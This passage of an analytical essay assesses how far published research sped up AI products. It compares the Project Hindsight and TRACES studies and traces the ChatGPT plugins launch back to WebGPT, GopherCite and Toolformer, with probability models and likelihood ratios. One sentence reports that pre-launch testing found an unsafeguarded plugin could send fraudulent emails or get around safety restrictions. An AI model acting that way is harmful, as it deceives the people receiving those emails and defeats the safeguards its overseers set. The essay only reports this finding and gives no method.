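Among the twin discoveries, venture capital invested nearby made no detectable difference, although it had also seemed to matter in an ordinary comparison that didn't hold the discovery constant. Hsu told Knowledge at Wharton that the unimportance of such resources was perhaps the biggest surprise. Venture capital may have seemed to matter in the ordinary comparison because researchers with commercially promising work tend to be in places with a lot of it. The same error is easy to make with agents. If frontier developers hire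 the people who wrote the most useful papers, the papers will seem to reach products because those people moved.

Both teams published, so the study compares teams and can't measure what publication does. To measure that, researchers would need pairs in which one team published and the other kept the same discovery secret, and they would have to follow other companies' products rather than the authors' own start-ups. Under Marx and Hsu's definition, a paper that OpenAI copied into a product would count as not commercialized unless one of its authors was also involved in a start-up based on it. Even with a better definition, a 1% rate might yield only a few cases, because there may not be many hundreds of twin papers about agents.

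Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains why databases of twin discoveries can't show how often independent discovery happens, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how soon a company would have found a method itself. One database contains 10,927 twin discoveries in a collection of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one for every 2,700 papers. But the search finds only pairs with the right mix of characteristics, such as similar citations, so the true rate could be much higher. The database also has no record of an independent discovery that goes unpublished, and a team may abandon its version after seeing a rival's paper, or a company may keep its version private.

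## One launch traced through all the evidence: ChatGPT plugins

Anyone who traces a product back to research has to decide how far back to look and what to count. Two US government studies from the 1960s made these choices differently and reached opposite conclusions about basic research. The same choices affect the results of tracing ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched on 23 March 2023. Plugins are a useful case for combining different kinds of evidence because OpenAI named some of its sources and listed the people who worked on the launch.

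### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense started Project Hindsight to find out how much the research it funded had contributed to its new weapons. Teams made up mainly of its own scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes their method. A team compared a system with its predecessor and looked for new science or technology. It asked the people who had used each new idea where they got it, then asked the people they named the same question, and continued until it reached the originator.

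The teams called each step an event, meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events. In 61% of them, the researchers were trying to meet the needs of a specific system, and only a handful were basic science. The teams had about three months for each system, and the office estimated that they had found between a third and a half of the events a more thorough search would find, so a full count might have been 1,400 to 2,100.

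The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded to Hindsight's preliminary findings with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material for computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique that uses solidified gases). It classed about 70% of the events as "nonmission" research, done to understand something without an application in mind, and concluded that all five innovations originated in this kind of research.

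#### How much the time window explains

Hindsight's teams counted only work done after 1945, roughly the 20 years before the systems they studied. They found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so their window would inevitably miss some of it. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites were first used commercially, in computers.

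This table shows how much of the research in TRACES had already happened at three points before an innovation.

| Years before the innovation | Nonmission events so far | Mission-oriented events so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

A 20-year window would have excluded 70% of the nonmission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Kostoff concludes from such data in *Federal Research Impact Assessment* (1995) that an arbitrary cut-off denies basic research adequate recognition and that future studies should cover many decades.

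The window explains only part of the difference between TRACES and Hindsight. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission research, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of those. It would keep between 19 and all 30 of the other events, depending on how late the development work came. Nonmission research would then make up 41 to 53% of the remaining events. That is well below 70%, but still far above Hindsight's share, which was only a handful of 710 events.

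Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study traced. Hindsight's teams looked for improvements on an earlier weapon, so they left out any science that both weapons relied on. TRACES covered new kinds of civilian inventions. Its researchers also had a lot of freedom in classifying events, because a separate team studied each innovation independently.

Both sponsors also had an interest in the result. Lane (2023), in *H*, the chapter on the two projects in an alphabetical guide to innovation policy, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. The foundation also influenced Hindsight's wording. After its officials and others expressed concern about a draft, the Defense Department changed the conclusion that recent undirected research had contributed very little to one that recent research had contributed most when it was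 oriented towards a need.

#### What neither count could show

Counting events also treats them all as equally important. The creation of the transistor, one of Hindsight's few basic science events, changed how engineers built almost every later weapon, yet it counts once, like an improvement to a single component. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole, and pointed out that engineers also depended on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had learned as students.

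Neither total shows how much later a technology would have arrived without a given event. Two decades later, Mansfield did ask companies about delay, but he too had to choose a time limit, and some people in the drug industry told him that his limit of 15 years was too short.

Kostoff notes that researchers usually trace backwards from successes because the records are easier to find and sponsors have little interest in unsuccessful research. He also warns that dividing the benefits of an innovation among its many contributors is "a very difficult and highly arbitrary process". Both problems apply to plugins. People study the case because the launch happened, and several papers could be credited with contributing to it.

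### What OpenAI launched

A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, the service's programmers wrote a short description of what it could do and technical documentation on how to call it. OpenAI's software added both to the model's input, and the model could call the service when a user's request required it. Twelve organizations, including Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, created the first plugins. OpenAI hosted two more, a web browser and a code interpreter that ran Python, and released the code for a third that searched a customer's own documents.

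The list of possible sources depends heavily on the window, as it did for weapons.

| Window before launch | Earlier work that falls within it |
|---|---|
| Two months | Toolformer |
| Two years | Also ReAct, WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot 2, LaMDA 2, MRKL and TALM |
| Seven years | Also OpenAI's World of Bits and Universe |

An investigator who searched only the two months before the launch would find a paper from Meta and might stop there. A search going back two years would find candidates from at least four companies. If the search went back seven years, the oldest candidates would be OpenAI's own attempts to have an AI operate a computer.

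### What the announcement acknowledges

OpenAI names earlier research only for browsing. It describes letting models read the internet as "motivated by past work" and gives four examples: its own WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite, Meta's BlenderBot 2 and Google's LaMDA 2.

This is better evidence than most of the references in OpenAI's system cards, because "motivated by" describes a cause, unlike "related to". But the phrase doesn't show that the design came from the earlier work. It would be accurate whether engineers had reused WebGPT's browser or the older projects had merely persuaded a manager that browsing was worth offering. It also covers four systems, so it can't show which of them mattered.

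The list of examples ends with "and others", with a link on "others". Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI writes that many developers are "experimenting with similar ideas", with a separate link on each of those four words. The name Toolformer doesn't appear in the visible text, but any of the five links could lead to the paper. Readers can check by following the links in a copy archived in March 2023, since OpenAI could have changed where they lead after that.

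Even a link to Toolformer would be weaker evidence than it might seem. If the word "others" linked to it, OpenAI would be crediting the paper as a reason for adding browsing, although the paper more closely resembles the third-party plugins. If "similar ideas" linked to it, OpenAI would be presenting Toolformer as parallel work, which is closer to claiming independent invention than to acknowledging the paper's influence.

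OpenAI also gives a reason unrelated to research, which is that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. If so, demand alone might have led the company to build something like them in 2023.

### Who worked on it

The announcement ends with a list of 56 contributors, in roughly alphabetical order and without their roles. At least three of them, Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman, co-wrote the WebGPT paper, but its first author, Reiichiro Nakano, is not listed. The list also includes Jacob Menick, first author of GopherCite, which he worked on at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI. None of Toolformer's authors is listed.

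Hindsight's teams found that ideas moved from science into technology, and from technology into use, largely through personal contact. The contributor list for plugins is the best public evidence of such contact. Based on that list, people working on plugins very likely knew in detail how WebGPT and GopherCite had been built and where they failed. The list doesn't establish that Hilton, Kim, Schulman or Menick worked on the browser, since they could have been training the model to use plugins in general or testing its safety.

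The product itself offers some support. Like WebGPT, the browsing plugin read pages through a text-only browser and searched with Microsoft's Bing. It also displayed its sources, and both WebGPT and GopherCite were trained to support their answers with quotations. But each similarity has another explanation. Text is the natural input for a language model, Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI says that displaying sources helps users check answers and gives credit to the websites.

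DeepMind published GopherCite in March 2022, about a year before the launch. Its first author, Menick, moved to OpenAI and could have explained most of the general method in person, which makes the effect of publication harder to isolate, as with Yao and ReAct. OpenAI also had WebGPT, which was older than GopherCite and did much the same thing.

The list also connects plugins to later products, because one of the 56 people on it, Isa Fulford, went on to help build deep research and ChatGPT agent. Someone tracing those products could therefore count plugins as a source and count WebGPT twice, once directly and once through plugins.

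### Toolformer

Toolformer came out on 9 February 2023, 42 days before plugins, and both let a language model call outside software. The investor Nat Friedman said OpenAI had productized the Toolformer concept. He didn't work at OpenAI, so his remark is better evidence of how the resemblance looked to outsiders than of what the developers had read.

The GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI published nine days before it announced plugins, cites the paper, so somebody at OpenAI knew it. The first claim of influence is therefore close to certain for the company, though not for the particular people who designed plugins.

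The case that OpenAI used Toolformer is much weaker. Toolformer retrained a model on text with tool calls inserted, so that the model learned when a call would help. With plugins, the instructions for a new service went into the model's prompt, so Expedia could add its service without OpenAI retraining the model. OpenAI may well have trained the model to follow such instructions, perhaps borrowing from Toolformer, but the announcement doesn't describe any training. The general idea of connecting a language model to tools was also older than Toolformer, since the MRKL and TALM papers appeared in 2022.

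The dates leave little time for the paper to have shaped the design. Before launch, OpenAI had to settle on an interface, document it and find partners, who then had to build their plugins. OpenAI's staff and outside testers also looked for ways to misuse plugins, and found that one without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. If all the work after settling the interface took four weeks, OpenAI settled it by 23 February, two weeks after the paper came out. In two weeks OpenAI could have borrowed a detail from the paper, but it could hardly have conceived of a platform, approved it and designed it. If the work took six weeks or more, OpenAI had settled the interface by the day the paper came out.

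OpenAI writes that safety guided the platform "from day one", but it doesn't say when work on the platform began. That date would probably settle most of the question about Toolformer.

### The four claims for three papers

The evidence supports different verdicts for the three papers:

| Claim | WebGPT | GopherCite | Toolformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers knew it | Certain | Certain | Almost certain for the company |
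| They used it | Very likely, for browsing | Likely, for browsing | Possible, for details |
| They needed it | Plausible | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Publication made the launch earlier | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The case that OpenAI used the research is strongest for WebGPT, but the case that publishing it sped up the launch is weakest. OpenAI gained its experience of training a model to browse from that project, and without it the browser might have taken longer to build or worked less well. But OpenAI would have gained the same experience without publishing the paper. Publication could conceivably have helped indirectly, if WebGPT encouraged other laboratories to work on browsing and their results then encouraged OpenAI. However, DeepMind published GopherCite only about three months after WebGPT, so it had probably started that work before WebGPT was published.

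The "unlikely" verdicts in the last two columns have different reasons for GopherCite and Toolformer. OpenAI already had a system similar to GopherCite, so that paper probably didn't speed up the launch. Toolformer probably didn't either, because OpenAI was already far along with its own design. If internal records showed that the team started on third-party plugins only after 9 February, the verdicts on Toolformer would change a lot, but those on GopherCite would not.

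### How long independent invention would take

An investigator needs an estimate of *I*, the date of independent invention, to convert these verdicts into months. A simple model shows how *I* depends on the number of groups working on the problem.

Assume that a single group would need 24 months on average to find a method, and that its chance of success is the same every month, however long it has been trying. The probability that it still hasn't succeeded after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/24). If *n* such groups work independently, the probability that none has succeeded is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

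P(no group has succeeded by month *t*) = e^(−*nt*/24)

Adding up this probability over all future months gives the expected wait for the first success, which is 24/*n* months. A single group would take 24 months on average, and the first of four groups to succeed would take six.

The time to the first success varies widely around the average. With four groups, there is a 50% chance that at least one succeeds within 4.2 months and a 10% chance that none does within 13.8 months.

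The product may also have to wait for other things. Let *s* be the slack, the number of months between the day the published method is ready for use and the day everything else is ready. (In the notation of the acceleration formula, *s* is *M* − *P* − *d*.) The paper then speeds up the launch only by the part of the wait that exceeds *s*. If *m* is the expected wait, the expected acceleration is

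*m* × e^(−*s*/*m*)

| Groups | Expected wait | Expected acceleration with no slack | With six months of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 18.7 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.2 months |
| 8 | 3 months | 3 months | 0.4 months |

Without slack, going from one group to four cuts the acceleration to a quarter. With six months of slack, it cuts the acceleration to less than an eighth, because one of the groups is quite likely to find the method before the product could have used it. Crowded fields and slow launches together therefore reduce a paper's effect more than either would suggest alone.

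#### Where the model may mislead

Dividing by *n* assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. If they are all waiting for the same thing, such as a better base model, adding groups hardly shortens the wait for it, and several may succeed within weeks of getting it.

Kostoff makes a similar argument about an earlier set of case studies, a follow-up to TRACES that covered ten innovations. The researchers had stressed the role of the technical entrepreneur who drives a project forward. Kostoff thinks the accumulated knowledge in many fields mattered more, because once it existed, many people or groups could exploit it. He accepts that the entrepreneurs brought the innovations about sooner, but argues that the state of knowledge always determined the pace. On this view, the chance of success is close to zero until the necessary knowledge exists and then rises sharply, so a paper that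 adds only the last piece of that knowledge saves little time.

The model also assumes that the first group to succeed shares its method. If that group keeps the method secret, OpenAI has to wait until it succeeds itself or another group publishes. With four other groups working on the problem, OpenAI's expected wait is 24/5, or 4.8 months, if all four would publish, and 24 months if none would.

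OpenAI's remark about developers experimenting with similar ideas suggests that *n* was large in early 2023, at least for connecting ChatGPT to other software. Many of those developers were posting their work publicly. The 24-month period is only an illustration and could easily be too long for an idea as simple as putting a tool's documentation into a prompt.

### The formula applied to plugins

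ChatGPT plugins launched 1.4 months after Toolformer appeared on 9 February 2023. If OpenAI used the paper, took one month to turn it into a feature, and had everything else ready only at launch, the feature would have been ready 0.4 months before it was needed. The answer then depends almost entirely on what OpenAI would have done without the paper.

| Assumption about independent invention | Expected acceleration |
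|---|---|
| OpenAI already had an equally good design by 9 February | 0 |
| 24 groups would have shared the method, each needing 24 months on average | 0.7 months |
| Four such groups | 5.6 months |
| OpenAI alone, also needing 24 months on average | 23.6 months |

The twelve finished plugins make the first row by far the most likely, but the small remaining probability has a large effect on the average. An investigator who gives the first row 95% and the third row 5% gets an expected acceleration of 0.28 months, or about eight or nine days, although the most likely answer is zero. Replacing the third row with the fourth raises the average to more than a month. Reporting only the average would hide that almost nobody with these beliefs expects the true figure to be close to it.

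OpenAI had more time to use GopherCite before the launch, but also more time to spare. If OpenAI had needed six months to turn the paper into a feature, the method would have been ready in September 2022, six months before the launch. With four groups working on browsing and no WebGPT, the expected acceleration would be 2.2 months, as in the earlier table. Because OpenAI already had WebGPT, the expected acceleration is zero, unless GopherCite contained something important that WebGPT lacked.

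These estimates treat 23 March as the relevant date, but OpenAI at first gave access only to a small number of developers and paying subscribers, and planned to expand gradually. A paper that sped up the first release by a month might not have sped up general access if OpenAI would have spent the same month watching for problems either way.

### Combining the evidence

GopherCite is the best paper for showing how to combine the evidence, because the evidence that OpenAI used it is good but not conclusive. The probabilities here are illustrative. An investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that OpenAI drew on the paper for its browsing plugin.

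| Evidence | Chance if OpenAI used the paper | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement names GopherCite | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| The first author is a contributor | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| The browser displays its sources | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 90, which would raise the odds to 22.5 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

That figure is too high, because the first two pieces of evidence are connected. Menick may have helped to write the acknowledgement, or a colleague may have mentioned his paper out of courtesy. With GopherCite's first author on the team, the announcement might well name the paper even if nobody had used it. If the chance of that is 40%, compared with 60% if the team did use the paper, the acknowledgement has a ratio of only 1.5 instead of 10 once Menick's presence has been counted. The three pieces together then have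 a ratio of 13.5, and the probability of use is 77%.

The evidence is still strong, since it raises the probability that OpenAI used the paper from 20% to 77%. The estimates of acceleration assume that publication sped up the launch in 5% of the cases in which OpenAI used the paper, and by an average of three months in those cases. The percentage is low because OpenAI already had WebGPT. The estimates also assume that, if OpenAI used the paper, the three pieces of evidence are equally likely whether or not it saved time. The evidence then raises the probability of acceleration from 1% to just under 4%, and the expected acceleration from about one day to three and a half days. Even proof that the team had used GopherCite would raise the probability only to 5%.

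#### Evidence with a shared origin

An investigator could easily count the same fact several times with Toolformer. The list of evidence might include the 42-day gap, the resemblance between the paper and the product, Friedman's remark, and a few articles that also call plugins a version of Toolformer. But Friedman and the journalists could also see the dates and the resemblance, and may have had no other evidence. Giving five commentators a ratio of 3 each would produce a combined ratio of 243, but the true combined ratio is close to 1 if all five were reacting to the same two public facts, which the investigator has already counted.

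Kostoff recommends using several methods to assess the effects of research, because agreement between them gives users more confidence and disagreement is often instructive. This is good advice when the methods can go wrong in different ways. Hindsight's interviews and documents were not fully independent, because the hundreds of people the teams questioned had searched old files as well as their memories. If an engineer found a report in those files and then remembered being influenced by it, the recollection and the report would not be independent pieces of evidence.

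For plugins, the acknowledgement, the contributor list and the account of user demand all come from one page that OpenAI wrote to promote a product. The papers' author lists and publication dates come from elsewhere, and OpenAI had no control over most of them. A careful investigator would group the evidence this way before assigning any numbers, then ask how surprising each new item is given the items already counted. Menick's name would keep most of its weight as evidence because an outsider can check it against the GopherCite paper, but the mention of GopherCite a few paragraphs earlier on OpenAI's page would add much less.
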